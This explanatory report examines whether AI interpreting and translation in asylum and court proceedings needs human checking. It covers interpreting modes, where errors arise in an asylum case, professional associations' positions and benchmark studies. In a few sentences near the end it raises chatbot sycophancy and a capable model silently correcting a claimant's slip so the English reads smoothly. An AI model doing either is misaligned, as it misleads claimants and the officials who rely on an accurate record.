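# Human oversight of AI interpreting and translation in legal and immigration proceedings

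## How interpreting and translation work in an immigration case

Interpreters convert spoken or signed language into another language as people communicate, while translators convert written text. An asylum seeker who doesn't speak the country's language needs both, because officials question her aloud and also base their decision on documents such as an application form, a birth certificate, a police report or printouts of threats sent to her phone. People often call both jobs "translating", but translation is much easier to check. A translator can look up a word and reread the page, whereas an interpreter has only seconds, and the original words are lost unless somebody recorded them.

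Software can now interpret and translate quickly and cheaply. Associations of translators and interpreters argue that it should not be used in courts, asylum interviews or other legal settings unless a qualified human checks the result. To judge that argument, readers need to know who interprets and translates now, where mistakes occur, and who can catch them.

### The modes of interpreting

In consecutive interpreting, the speaker pauses and the interpreter repeats the message in the other language, usually with notes. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, in *Contract Court Interpreters in The Federal Court*, requires this mode for witness testimony. The interpreter speaks in the first person ("I saw him", never "she says she saw him") and keeps as close as possible to the original, "without improving or omitting". In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker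 is still talking, in a whisper or through a headset, typically a few seconds behind. Courts use it so a party can follow everything English speakers in the room hear. Sight translation is a hybrid in which the interpreter reads a document in one language and speaks it aloud in another.

Whether an interpreter works consecutively or simultaneously affects the evidence. In consecutive interpreting, the speaker pauses for the interpreter, which breaks up the story. The Council of Europe's *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* (CEPEJ, 2026) gives the example of an asylum hearing where the judge chooses simultaneous interpreting over portable headsets so that the applicant can tell her story without interruption and take questions at the end.

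In simultaneous interpreting, mental fatigue sets in after about 30 minutes and accuracy drops markedly, however experienced the interpreter is, according to NAJIT (2019), the US association of judiciary interpreters and translators. NAJIT cites a 1998 University of Geneva study, which concluded that interpreters judge their own output less reliably the longer they work. Tired interpreters therefore make more errors and are less able to correct them. Human interpreters already work under human supervision when the stakes justify it and the budget allows. For long hearings, the federal courts use team interpreting, in which two or more interpreters alternate and the one who is resting monitors the one who is speaking (U.S. Courts, *Guide to Judiciary Policy*).

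Relay interpreting goes through a third language when no available interpreter knows both of the languages needed. CEPEJ gives the example of a defendant in a German-language trial who speaks only Kyrgyz. One interpreter translates from Kyrgyz into Russian, a second translates from Russian into German, and replies go back through the same two interpreters. CEPEJ treats relay as a last resort because each extra step adds delay and another chance of error. The second interpreter also cannot detect a mistake in the first step unless the result makes no sense.

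### One claim, from the border to an appeal

A hypothetical woman from the Guatemalan highlands claims asylum in the United States. Her first language is Ixil, a Mayan language, and she speaks some Spanish and no English. Few real claimants go through every stage described below, and even the first has become hard to reach. Romo (2026), in *Trump effectively ended asylum*, reports that an asylum ban, mass firings and new legal manoeuvres have all but closed the system. The Supreme Court agreed on 13 November to hear the dispute over the suspension of asylum access at the southern border, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up case over Trump effort to suspend asylum access* (2026). The procedure is still in the regulations, and it shows where a case needs interpreting or translation.

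**Border screening.** An asylum officer from U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) interviews her to decide whether she has a "credible fear", meaning a significant possibility that she could establish a right to protection. The officer arranges the interpreter under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Credible fear determinations involving stowaways and applicants for admission* (2026), but may be unable to find one who speaks Ixil. In a 2013 memo, *Processing Credible Fear Cases when a Rare Language Interpreter is Unavailable*, USCIS told asylum offices to schedule the interview anyway and find out whether the person can manage in another language. Its example was an Ixil speaker who knew some Spanish. She may therefore have to use a second language when she first explains why she fled.

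At the end of the interview, the officer goes over a written summary of the main facts with the applicant so that she can correct errors. This safeguard is limited because the same interpreter interprets the summary for her. If he consistently confuses two words, he will turn her word into the wrong English one and then turn that back into her original word, so she will hear exactly what she said. She may bring someone of her choosing to the interview, and a bilingual companion is the person most likely to notice the error. A supervisor must also review the officer's decision, but cannot detect a language error by reading only the English file.

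**The written application.** If the case goes to court, or if the applicant applied from inside the country, she must complete a long form in English. A lawyer's assistant, a volunteer, a cousin or a phone app may translate her answers, and she cannot read the result.

The written form now carries more weight. Since 28 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026) has allowed USCIS to send certain applications filed from inside the country to immigration court without first interviewing the applicant. Human Rights First's *HRF Guidance Regarding Asylum Office IFR* (2026) warns that answers on the form, particularly about past criminal charges or convictions, may be enough to trigger this. Mistranslating "the soldiers detained me" as "I was arrested for a crime" could therefore lead to a referral without an interview. The Immigration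 Policy Tracking Project's *DHS allows asylum officers to bypass some interviews* (2026) reports that the department expects the change to affect about 444,000 pending cases and to produce more than 132,000 such referrals a year. It adds that a judge may then reject the application without a hearing, in which case no interpreter takes part and the decision-maker has only the written translation. Legal service groups have challenged the rule in a federal court in Washington. The government argues that they lack standing to sue, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Groups Can't Halt Rule Skipping Asylum Interviews*.

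Her foreign-language evidence needs English translations produced by a person, not an automatic online translator. The original stays in the file with the English, so a mistake can be found for as long as the file exists, but only if somebody reads both. A bilingual lawyer on either side might do this for a Spanish police report, but probably nobody will for a handwritten letter in Ixil.

Who supplies the interpreter at an asylum interview depends on how the claimant got there. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for Asylum and Withholding of Removal* (2025) requires an applicant from inside the country to bring an interpreter at her own expense, and coming without one may count as failing to appear. If an applicant came through border screening and USCIS kept her case, the agency arranges the interpreter and must also record the interview and prepare a verbatim transcript. The regulation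 does not require a recording for applicants from inside the country.

Before the pandemic, contractors listened by telephone to asylum interviews to monitor the applicant's interpreter, according to the American Immigration Council's *USCIS is Preventing Asylum Seekers from Bringing Their Own Interpreters to Interviews*. The government then banned applicants' own interpreters and provided free telephone interpreters in 47 languages. That arrangement expired in September 2023, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues temporary rule*, and applicants again had to bring an interpreter.

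The government pays for interpreters at immigration court hearings. Under the Department of Justice's *Immigration Court Practice Manual*, the court uses staff interpreters, contract interpreters and telephone services, and a party should request an interpreter at least 30 days ahead. SOSi, a contractor, says in *Providing Immigration Court Interpreting Services for the U.S. Department of Justice* that it covers more than 200 languages. The claimant testifies, and at the end the judge often reads out a decision. NAJIT's *Why Interpret at Immigration Court?* describes this decision as twenty minutes to an hour of dense legal language, read fairly quickly and interpreted by one person with no colleague listening. The longer decisions therefore run well past the half hour at which NAJIT expects accuracy to drop.

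During testimony, only the interpreter herself or a bilingual lawyer could notice a mistake. Under the federal courts' protocol, an interpreter who discovers a critical mistake should raise her hand and ask the judge for permission to correct the record.

Appeals from immigration judges go to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which works mainly from the written record. In the federal courts, the interpreter's English version is the record of the testimony. When a transcript contains only the English, a reader on appeal cannot tell whether a contradiction came from the claimant or from an interpreter's error. For this reason, CEPEJ recommends that recordings capture the original speech as well as the interpretation.

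Getting that far is difficult. *Fast-tracked and without a lawyer, Modesto family's asylum case ends in denial* (Daly, 2026) is about a couple from Michoacán, Mexico, who believed they had until 2029 to find a lawyer and gather evidence. In mid-August they learned by letter that the court had moved their hearing up by three years. They lost their asylum case, and an appeal costs $2,060.

### Why the wording matters so much

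People who flee seldom carry proof, so the main evidence is often the claimant's own account. The case then depends on a credibility assessment, in which an official judges whether the account is believable, based largely on its consistency and detail. Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, US adjudicators may count an inconsistency against a claimant even if it does not go to the heart of the claim.

The Ixil speaker tells her story at the border, on the form, in an interview and at a hearing, quite possibly through a different person each time and in two different languages. If one of them gets the month of an attack wrong, the file contains two dates, and it looks to the officer as if she has changed her story.

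An interpreter's choice of words can become evidence about a witness's credibility. *Problems in Immigration Court*, by the National Language Access Advocates Network, describes a case in which a human interpreter paraphrased a Buddhist woman's reaction to persecution as "Oh, my God". The judge relied on that phrase in finding her testimony not credible. This is a single case reported by an advocacy group, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. Still, a fair comparison between human interpreters and software has to include the mistakes human interpreters make.

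Trauma makes interpreting harder. CEPEJ notes that vulnerable speakers may talk in fragments, out of order and with long silences, and that apparent inconsistencies may come from stress rather than evasion. It wants interpreters to preserve these features. An interpreter who smooths a broken account into good English may make the claimant sound calm and rehearsed, or may hide a hesitation that the judge should have asked about. If a phrase is ambiguous, CEPEJ advises the judge to ask the speaker to clarify it on the record, rather than leaving the interpreter to pick a meaning.

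Official language labels are coarse. An interpreter for "Pashto" may not share the claimant's dialect, and according to the USCIS memo, a speaker of Pakistani Pashto might also speak Afghan Pashto, Punjabi or Urdu. In a small language community, the interpreter may know the claimant's family, which can make her afraid to speak. Software might remove that fear, but many of these languages are low-resource, with little digital text or recorded speech for AI systems to learn from, and machine errors are more frequent in them.

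Finally, many claimants go through this process without a lawyer. In August, the Associated Press report *Many immigrants face deportation without a lawyer at their side in court* (Santana, 2026) cited an analysis by the Vera Institute of Justice, a think tank. According to that analysis, about 3.2 million deportation cases are pending in the United States, and in 52% of them, or roughly 1.7 million, the person has no lawyer. A 2024 Congressional Research Service study found that 19% of people without a lawyer won asylum or another way to stay, compared with 47% of those with one. Some of that gap surely reflects lawyers choosing stronger cases. But without a lawyer, a claimant may have nobody on their side who reads the English file and could catch language errors.

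### How machine interpreting works

In machine interpreting, software translates live speech and delivers the result as speech or captions. The older design runs three programs in sequence: speech recognition turns the sound into text, machine translation puts that text into the other language, and speech synthesis reads the result aloud. Another component has to detect when the speaker has finished or, in simultaneous use, decide how long to wait before starting. The system translates incomplete thoughts if it starts too early and falls behind the speaker if it starts too late.

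An error at one step is passed on to the next. Suppose a Spanish speaker says *sesenta* (sixty) and the speech recogniser outputs *setenta* (seventy). The translation program receives a grammatical sentence with the wrong number in it and translates it accurately, and a confident-sounding voice reads out the result. If the speaker hesitated over the number, the hesitation is usually lost at the first step, because plain text does not record it.

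Newer models use a single network to translate speech directly into speech. This can reduce the delay and keep some of the speaker's tone, but it makes the translation harder to check. A chain of separate models produces a text in each language, and a reviewer can compare the two line by line. A direct model doesn't have to produce either text, although developers can build models that generate text alongside the audio.

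Phone apps, earbuds and video-meeting software now offer live speech translation to ordinary users. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025), by the Apple researchers Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, examines how such systems differ from human interpreters. Some studies find that the systems match or outperform human interpreters on accuracy measures, yet users in real situations still tend to prefer the human. The researchers argue that this is because the benchmarks leave out much of what an interpreter does. They defined interpreting by three features (immediacy, physical presence in the situation, and freedom to act) and judged that machines met the human standard only on immediacy.

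The interpreter's freedom to act matters most in an asylum interview. Sperber and colleagues describe what a good interpreter does when she is unsure. If the doubt concerns a minor detail, she generalises. If it concerns something important, she asks the speaker, and if she cannot ask, she admits that she missed it. When this keeps happening because the sound is bad, she warns the listeners or refuses to go on. The speech translation systems of 2025 were "rather static" and produced output whatever the conditions. Sperber and colleagues thought that developers could teach large language models many of the separate behaviours by prompting or further training, but they expected that choosing when to use each one would be harder. Models have improved a great deal since then, and developers can instruct an app to ask when in doubt. Only a test of that app could show whether it asks at the right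 moment, in Ixil, with a frightened speaker and a poor microphone.

Sperber and colleagues drew mostly on conference interpreting, where the aim is to give an audience a clear and comfortable experience. Conference interpreters drop hesitations, shorten, and sometimes silently correct a speaker's slip. In a court, most of that would be misconduct. If a claimant says "2019" but means "2018", the interpreter has to say "2019" so that somebody can ask her about it. Improving a product to please users in business meetings may therefore make it worse for legal work.

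### What "unsupervised" means

Unsupervised use means using machine output in a case without a check by a qualified person who knows both languages. A qualified person is someone whose language skill, legal knowledge and ethics have been tested or certified for legal work. Use can be unsupervised even when people are present. For example, when an officer and a claimant talk through a tablet, neither can check the translation because each understands only one side of the conversation.

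A qualified person can intervene before, during or after use, with different effects for text and speech. Before anyone relies on a translated document, a translator can compare the machine's draft with the original and correct it, which is known as post-editing. Machine interpreting of speech cannot be checked this way in advance, so beforehand a person can only test the system in the language concerned, supply it with names and terms, or decide that the hearing needs a human interpreter.

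During a hearing or interview, a qualified interpreter can follow the machine's output and stop or correct it. This live monitoring resembles the job of the resting partner in a two-person interpreting team. CEPEJ asks that courts using automated systems provide human oversight and a way to verify or correct the output, and it urges particular caution with spoken exchanges.

After an interview or hearing, a reviewer can compare the recording with the machine's interpretation if the recording kept both languages. By then the officer or judge may already have disbelieved the claimant, who has to find the error, prove it and pay for the appeal before the deadline.

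## Why professional bodies reject unsupervised AI in legal settings

Associations of translators and interpreters generally oppose unsupervised use of AI, but they disagree about whether it is enough for a human to check the output. Some of their rules would let an asylum office use software to interpret an interview while a human interpreter listens and corrects it, but others require the interpreter to do the interpreting and allow software only as an aid.

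### What each body asks for

EULITA, the European Legal Interpreters and Translators Association, published its position on 15 March 2026. It opposes any use of AI to translate or interpret in legal settings "unless the outcome is checked" by someone qualified who knows both languages. Taken alone, that rule would allow AI to produce a translation for a person to check afterwards, but the rest of the statement is stricter. EULITA wants qualified people to keep providing the service in court, police, healthcare and migration settings, and its only example of how interpreters might use AI is preparing for an assignment. It doesn't specify when someone has to check spoken output, which is a problem because a judge has already heard the machine's sentence by the time an interpreter can object to it.

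In its August 2024 *Position Paper on the Use of AI in Interpreting*, the International Federation of Translators (FIT), an umbrella body that claims to represent over 65,000 practitioners, opposes replacing human interpreters with "unsupervised, unrevised" machine output, even as a stopgap when no interpreter is available. The paper's test case is a Czech draft bill that would let officials in residence proceedings use a "certified technical device" in place of a registered court interpreter. The *FIT Position Paper on Machine Translation in the Age of AI*, a June 2025 update of a 2019 text, counts a chatbot asked to translate as machine translation, so the federation's concerns extend to an official who pastes a claimant's letter into a chatbot.

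In December 2023, the American Translators Association (ATA) distinguished low-stakes translation, such as a diner reading a menu through an app, from high-stakes translation, such as for a patient facing a critical medical decision. In May 2025, it said that AI can make translators and interpreters more productive under expert oversight, but that only a trained professional can ensure accuracy in legal and public-sector work. That July, *Opposition to SB 357*, from the ATA and other organisations, urged Wisconsin lawmakers to withdraw a bill allowing courts to use AI instead of interpreters. The bill failed in March 2026, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 357* (2025).

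NAJIT's *SB357* (2025), a letter of 15 July about the same bill, is the strictest of these documents. The association wants the law to require qualified human interpreters in court proceedings, with AI tools used only "at their discretion and under their control". Yet it also asks that any bill replacing interpreters with AI name the permitted tools, specify who will evaluate them, and require the suitable ones to be certified. This second request doesn't fit well with the first, and may be a fallback in case legislators ignore it. NAJIT is more flexible about written translation. Its *Advocacy*, a log of its letters, includes one from June 2025 in which it asks the Supreme Court of Ohio to require human review of AI-generated translations.

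Hlavac (2025), in *AUSIT Position Statement*, set out the view of the Australian professional association that November, building on an earlier statement by NAATI, which certifies the country's translators and interpreters. AUSIT "does not endorse the use of raw, unedited MT or AI output" for professional purposes without oversight by a skilled professional. Hlavac ranks ways of working by how much the human does. For interpreting there are six steps:

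- an interpreter working without AI
- an interpreter with on-screen help for names and numbers
- an interpreter who can also see a machine-translated transcript
- a machine, with an interpreter who can intervene as it speaks
- a machine, with an interpreter who corrects it afterwards or at pauses
- a machine alone

He has a similar scale for written translation that matches steps to kinds of work. High-stakes, confidential documents belong with a translator who uses no AI, or who uses it only to check things like terminology where confidentiality rules allow. Post-editing suits large volumes of repetitive text. An asylum seeker's statement is confidential, high-stakes and not repetitive, so AUSIT seems stricter about written translation than EULITA, which would accept a machine draft that a professional had checked.

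British professional bodies have warned about AI interpreting and translation but have not set a rule on it. After the Home Office asked suppliers about automatic translation and transcription in 2025, the Chartered Institute of Linguists and the Institute of Translation and Interpreting wrote to it jointly. They said research had raised "red flags" about such tools, especially in the languages common in asylum cases, and urged it to talk to the researchers. Professional Interpreters for Justice (PI4J) made the same request in almost the same words. The Institute of Translation and Interpreting's *AI for Translation and Interpreting* (2025) endorses the approach of a European Language Council group that recommends "extreme caution" in legal and asylum settings.

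The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a body outside the profession that advises US state courts, tells them never to use machine translation for courtroom interactions. Its guide for courts, *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), allows machine drafts of forms and transcripts if a professional legal translator reviews them. It also allows staff to use an app for short exchanges outside the courtroom, such as giving directions to the bathroom. But Spulak is wary of using one for questions like where to file papers, because a wrong answer could damage somebody's case.

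In June 2026, CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's justice commission, adopted the loosest text. CEPEJ calls for "appropriate human oversight" without specifying how much or who should provide it. It aims for communication comparable to what a professional interpreter provides in person. A machine could in principle meet that standard, because it applies to the result and not to who produces it.

The table runs roughly from the strictest position on live interpreting to the loosest.

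| Body | Live interpreting in legal settings | Written translation |
|---|---|---|
| NAJIT, 2025 | Human interpreter always; AI as an aid | AI only if a professional checks it |
| American Translators Association, 2025 | Human interpreter always in court; AI as an aid | AI only if a professional checks it |
| NCSC (Spulak), 2025 | Human interpreter always in the courtroom | AI only if a professional checks it |
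| EULITA, 2026 | AI only if a professional checks it | AI only if a professional checks it |
| International Federation of Translators, 2024 | AI only if a professional supervises it | AI only if a professional supervises it |
| AUSIT (Hlavac), 2025 | AI only if a professional oversees it | AI as an aid at most, for high-stakes work |
| Chartered Institute of Linguists, Institute of Translation and Interpreting and PI4J, 2025 | Caution, no fixed rule | Caution, no fixed rule |
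| CEPEJ, 2026 | "Appropriate human oversight" | Outside its guidelines |

### The shared argument

These bodies give overlapping reasons, and the argument they share runs roughly as follows:

1. A small language error can decide a legal case.
2. People who know only one of the two languages cannot see the error.
3. Machines do worst in many of the languages that refugees speak.
4. Nobody answers for a machine's mistakes.
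5. Confidential information may leak through the software.
6. Therefore a qualified person must check the output, or do the work herself.

Small translation errors can have serious legal consequences. EULITA points out that AI systems sometimes turn an affirmative sentence into a negative one. Spulak gives the example of a person who misses a hearing because its date was mistranslated, after which the court rules against her by default or orders her arrest. Better software won't change the consequences of such an error, because they depend on how courts work.

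Translation software that is "99.9% accurate" might still damage a large share of asylum cases, because a single case may contain many statements that could matter. Suppose, using invented rates, that a case contains 500 such statements and the software makes a critical error in one statement out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the case is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. With one critical error in 10,000 statements, the chance is still about 5%.

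Human interpreters also make errors. According to UNSW Sydney's *Lost in translation?* (2026), more than 200 interpreting errors emerged in a Supreme Court of Victoria trial that involved no AI, and lawyers argued that the errors had distorted an Arabic-speaking witness's evidence. The trial continued only after a second interpreter had carried out a review and the transcripts had been reworked. EULITA writes that even the slightest inaccuracy can harm a fair trial and that "such risk must not be taken". Read literally, that would rule out human interpreters too. A more defensible position would be that software should not add to the risk that courts already accept from qualified people.

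AI translation errors can go unnoticed when nobody in the room knows both languages. NCSC staff watched a court try out a translation tool that kept rendering "court" as a place to play sports. Spulak says the visitors were confused, and the employees couldn't work out why because they didn't speak the language. The Czech bill would have had the same problem. It gave the foreigner until the end of the interpreted proceeding to object to the interpretation, but the International Federation of Translators replied that neither the foreigner nor the officer would typically know both languages.

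This premise holds regardless of how accurate today's systems are. As systems improve, their remaining errors may become harder to catch, because an officer who has seen a hundred fluent and correct interpretations has little reason to question the next one. The American Translators Association calls this misleading appearance of accuracy one of the greatest dangers of AI translation.

An officer and a claimant can't check a human interpreter's work any more than they can check a machine's. If errors they can't detect were reason enough to require a checker, every interpreter would need a second interpreter. The associations partly accept this. NAJIT and the American Translators Association co-signed an August 2024 letter to the Maryland judiciary on the need for team interpreting. But they don't call for a second interpreter at every asylum interview in their statements on AI. The associations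 therefore need another reason to trust a person working alone but not a machine working alone.

The best available reason to prefer a qualified interpreter to unsupervised AI is that she has passed an examination and can be held responsible for her work. A good interpreter also notices some of her own mistakes and asks when she hasn't understood. These are real differences, but many claimants don't have a qualified interpreter and have to rely on a relative or their own second language. A developer could also reduce these differences by submitting a system to an independent examination, which is more or less what NAJIT's request for evaluation and certification implies.

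The professional bodies' argument about the languages refugees speak is the one that depends most directly on how accurate AI is now. According to figures cited by Hlavac, ten of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages supply 85% of the text that AI systems learn from. A chatbot asked to translate into Rohingya, or into the Aboriginal language Warlpiri, often produces something that looks like a translation, but a speaker may find it inaccurate or sometimes just a nonsensical collection of words. NAJIT adds that many of Latin America's Indigenous languages are passed on mainly by speech, so there is little text to collect.

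Hlavac also points out that medical appointments, police interviews and court conferences are usually private, so developers rarely get recordings of them and may train on talks, customer calls and other public or commercial material instead. A system could therefore be good at Arabic in general but unprepared for a frightened Arabic speaker answering an official's questions, and training it on more internet text won't fix that.

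Still, this premise doesn't justify one rule for every language. Poor results in Rohingya are weak evidence about Spanish, for which the software has far more training data. Hlavac reports that tools for Burmese and Tibetan had improved enough to give translators a draft they could sometimes use. He also warns that developers keep changing their models, so a test only shows how good a system was on the day of the test. Anyone who relies on this premise therefore has to keep checking it for each language and each version. NCSC seems to accept this, since Spulak bases the courtroom ban on what machine translation could do in 2025 and tells courts to re-evaluate the technology regularly.

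**Nobody answers for mistakes.** NAJIT points out that human interpreters take an oath and put their names and credentials on the record. EULITA says that software companies either avoid liability or limit it to the licence fee, and that it is unclear whether the minister or other official who chose the software would be liable.

More accurate software wouldn't solve this accountability problem, but a legislature could by making the agency or the supplier liable for damage caused by a mistranslation. The International Federation of Translators says that suppliers should be liable when their devices fail. This problem means that someone must take responsibility, but not that it must be an interpreter who has checked each sentence.

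**Confidential information.** The risk to confidentiality depends on which AI product an agency buys and on what terms. Hlavac compares two versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI may use conversations in the free version to improve its models, but by default it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data, and those customers control how long the data is kept. The American Translators Association overstated the risk in June 2025 when it warned that everything people enter into free AI interpreting tools "enters the public domain". Human review doesn't remove the risk, because the provider already has the claimant's statement by the time a translator sees the draft. Confidentiality concerns therefore support banning certain tools, whether or not a human checks the output.

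The associations' conclusion also depends on two assumptions, that a qualified person would catch the errors and that no cheaper method would do so equally well. The first needs to be tested against evidence on how well people review machine output. The second is less secure than it used to be, because a court could have a separately built system translate the output back into the original language and flag any mismatch. That check might miss mistakes that both systems make, but it might also catch some that a tired reviewer misses. EULITA, NAJIT and the International Federation of Translators don't compare human review with automated checks.

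The conclusion depends partly on accuracy, even though several of the premises don't. The harm a check prevents is roughly the number of critical errors, times the share the checker catches, times the harm each would have done. If software made such errors far less often than qualified interpreters do, having a person check every line would prevent little harm. The premises about hidden errors and responsibility would then support lighter measures, such as recordings in both languages, regular sampling and making the agency liable for its mistakes. Nobody has shown that software is that accurate in asylum interviews, which is part of why the associations' argument is strong.

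### Do the associations just protect their members' income?

A rule that qualified professionals must do or check all legal interpreting and translation guarantees them work. The bodies proposing the rule represent these professionals and are open about it. One reason the International Federation of Translators gives is that unsupervised machines undermine "the role of professional interpreters and translators". The American Translators Association says its mission is to promote the value of translators and interpreters.

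NAJIT's advocacy log shows interpreters' financial interest. Since 2022, NAJIT has written in support of better pay for interpreters in states including Minnesota, New Mexico, North Carolina and Nevada. In its letter to the Supreme Court of Ohio, it opposed new categories of interpreter, arguing that they would lower standards. It may well be right about the standards, but high entry requirements also limit competition. Courts have to pay for the interpreters. Slator's *Wisconsin Bill Proposes English as State Language, and Allows AI Court Interpreting* quotes a sponsor of the bill complaining that local courts sometimes fly interpreters in from other states.

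The associations reply that AI would save less than it appears to. The International Federation of Translators calls the savings a "false economy" because failures would cost far more than using people properly, but it gives no figures for either cost. EULITA rightly points out that revising machine output also costs money, though that cost comes from the rule EULITA recommends. The American Translators Association thinks better training routes and better pay would solve a shortage by drawing more people into interpreting. That would probably help over several years, but not in time for a hearing next month.

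Legal aid groups, which represent clients who need language help and gain nothing from interpreters' fees, have reached conclusions similar to those of the professional bodies. In August 2026 CRLA, which serves rural Californians, reported on data that advocates had obtained from the state's courts through public records requests. It said the data showed serious errors by CA Court Translator, a voice-to-text translation application that at least 32 county courts had used at counters and clerks' windows at various times since about 2020. *Advocates call on CA Judicial Council to suspend automated translations* (2026), from the Los Angeles group LAFLA, reports a call for the state to stop using automated translation in its courts. The groups' evidence concerns one application at service counters, so we can't infer from it how the best current models would perform in an interview.

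Other support is less independent than it looks. Spulak relies partly on guidance from the American Translators Association, and a professor of interpreting studies, Mira Kadrić-Scheiber, prepared CEPEJ's guidelines. Consulting experts for such guidance is reasonable, but their agreement shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Australia's federal and state governments offer somewhat more independent support, because they pay for most of the country's interpreting and would benefit from a cheaper option. Hlavac reports that official guidelines there require or advise a human check on machine translations, though some are several years old.

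The profession's interests are also more mixed than the objection implies. *Is it AI or PE that worry translation professionals*, a 2025 analysis of survey answers, found that translators' main concerns about an AI-driven industry were still the familiar ones about machine translation and post-editing. A rule that allows machine drafts if a professional checks them would turn more translators into post-editors, so translators thinking only of themselves would be unlikely to choose it.

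The associations' self-interest doesn't make their premises false. Anyone can check whether an asylum officer understands Ixil, whatever the motives of the person who raises the question. Self-interest is a better reason to doubt claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as the unquantified harm of failure or the assumption that human review works. It may also be part of why the associations mostly compare AI with a qualified interpreter, when the claimant's actual alternative may be a relative. NAJIT argues that the government should provide a proper interpreter, and in July 2024 it backed a petition for rules on providing interpreters to people who apply for asylum from inside the United States. Providing them would help claimants a great deal and would also create work for interpreters.

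### Does it matter whether AI can reason?

Some of the associations' claims about AI are out of date. In June 2025 the American Translators Association wrote that AI "cannot think, reason, or use basic logic". Whether AI can think is debatable, but the leading models of late 2026 can reason and use logic well enough to prove new mathematical theorems and find faults in large computer programs. Hlavac's claim that machine interpreting doesn't reproduce tone at all is also too strong now, because models that translate speech directly into speech can keep some of it.

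EULITA and NAJIT make a related argument based on how the technology works. They say that language models generate likely sequences of words, and that translation is more than mathematics. But a court can't infer from the mechanism how often the output will be wrong. A system might be accurate just by predicting words, and even real understanding wouldn't stop it from mishearing a date over a bad microphone. The error rate can be learned only by testing the system on the kind of speech it will have to interpret.

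Two of NAJIT's other objections are weak for a different reason. One is that AI output may not align with Wisconsin's statutes and court procedures. An interpreter does need to know the state's legal terms, but if a witness gets the law wrong, the interpreter has to repeat the mistake. The other is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. That would be a serious problem if a chatbot answered a defendant's questions about a court order, but it is less clear how it would affect a system that only translates what other people say.

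Better reasoning may also create a problem that the associations don't mention. A capable model can often work out what somebody probably meant, so it might silently correct a claimant's slip, which a court interpreter must not do. Nobody would notice, because the English would make sense. Developers can tell a model not to do this, but an agency would still need to test whether the instruction works.

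The associations have a good case against unsupervised use even without their claims about what AI can never do. Errors can decide a claim, the people present can't see them, and it is currently unclear who would be responsible for them. EULITA makes mostly this argument, since it accepts that the software keeps improving and asks readers to focus on the risk. These reasons are enough to keep an untested system out of an asylum interview, but they don't justify NAJIT's stricter rule that a human must do the interpreting in court. For that, NAJIT would need evidence that an interpreter who corrects a machine serves the court worse than one who works without it.

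## How often AI translation goes wrong, and in which languages

Nobody has published an error rate for AI in real asylum interviews. Researchers have tested it on political speeches, a chief executive's interview, court judgments and recordings of Arabic dialects, and the results vary widely with the material. In the most useful recent test, the best product did better than most human interpreters on a prepared speech but worse than most of them on an unscripted interview, which is much closer to asylum testimony.

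### Live speech

*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial products with 26 human interpreters, 14 of them professionals and 12 advanced students. All interpreted the same English recordings simultaneously into Chinese. The products, tested in February 2026, included the translation features of Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting. One recording was a prepared speech on AI that Rishi Sunak gave as British prime minister. The other was an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Ding split each recording into two parts of about seven minutes.

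Two experienced interpreters, one of them Ding, scored the products' output, which was unlabeled and mixed in with human transcripts. They counted a major error whenever the output distorted, contradicted or left out a key message, and counted five minor errors as one major error. The table shows how many of the 26 humans each product beat on this measure.

| Product | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
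|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 22 | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 19 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 18 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the five products did worse than every human, including the students, on every recording. An agency that buys "AI interpreting" without testing the product could easily end up with one of those two.

In the first part of the interview, the best product had a weighted error count of 14.4, compared with an average of 7.9 for the professionals and 11.8 for the students. It made eleven major errors, more than one a minute.

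Better speech recognition wouldn't fix most of these errors. In the second part of the prepared speech, four of the best product's five major errors began with a misrecognised word or a misplaced sentence break, but in the interview fewer than one in five did. The rest of the interview errors arose when the software translated a more or less correct transcript. None of the products separated the two speakers' words, so a question and its answer could run together into one sentence. An app that makes the officer and the claimant take turns pressing a button would avoid that problem.

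Ding's study has only one prepared speech and one interview, so the gap might come from the speakers or the interview's faster pace rather than from spontaneity. It covers only English into Chinese. Half of the human performances had the help of a live transcript on screen, but the pattern held among the rest. The test favored the machines in one respect, because both speakers had standard native accents and the sound went straight into the software. The products have probably improved since February, but no equivalent test of the newer versions exists yet.

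### Legal documents

AI does better on written text. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) reports that in widely used languages, ordinary translation tests have become too easy to separate the leading models. Legal text is harder, but recent results are fairly good there too.

*TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2026) compared three Chinese translations of a judgment by Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal: the official human translation, one by OpenAI's GPT-4o alone, and one by the TransLaw system, in which several copies of GPT-4o divide the work. One copy looks up terms in the government's legal glossary, another translates, and four more check the draft for meaning, terminology, citations and style. Ten certified legal translators marked the three versions without knowing which was which. They gave the TransLaw system the highest marks for accuracy of legal meaning, and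 the human translation the highest for coherence and style.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is well behind current models, so this is a strong result for AI. But the test used only one judgment, written in formal, carefully edited English. Hong Kong publishes its official translations, so GPT-4o's training data may have included the one for this judgment. The translators also marked each paragraph out of ten instead of counting critical errors, so a translation could average nine and still have the wrong date in a crucial paragraph.

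The set-up made a big difference. On an automatic quality score, GPT-4o got 69 alone and 85 as part of TransLaw. When Xuan and Kit removed the glossary from versions of TransLaw running on three weaker models, each version's score fell by four to five points. An official who pastes a document into a chatbot is using something closer to GPT-4o alone than to TransLaw.

The results for Arabic look worse. Spulak cites a 2025 study by Altakhaineh and colleagues that compared human and ChatGPT translations of legal documents into Arabic. ChatGPT used imprecise legal terms and had trouble with long sentences that had several clauses, which left it unclear who was responsible for what.

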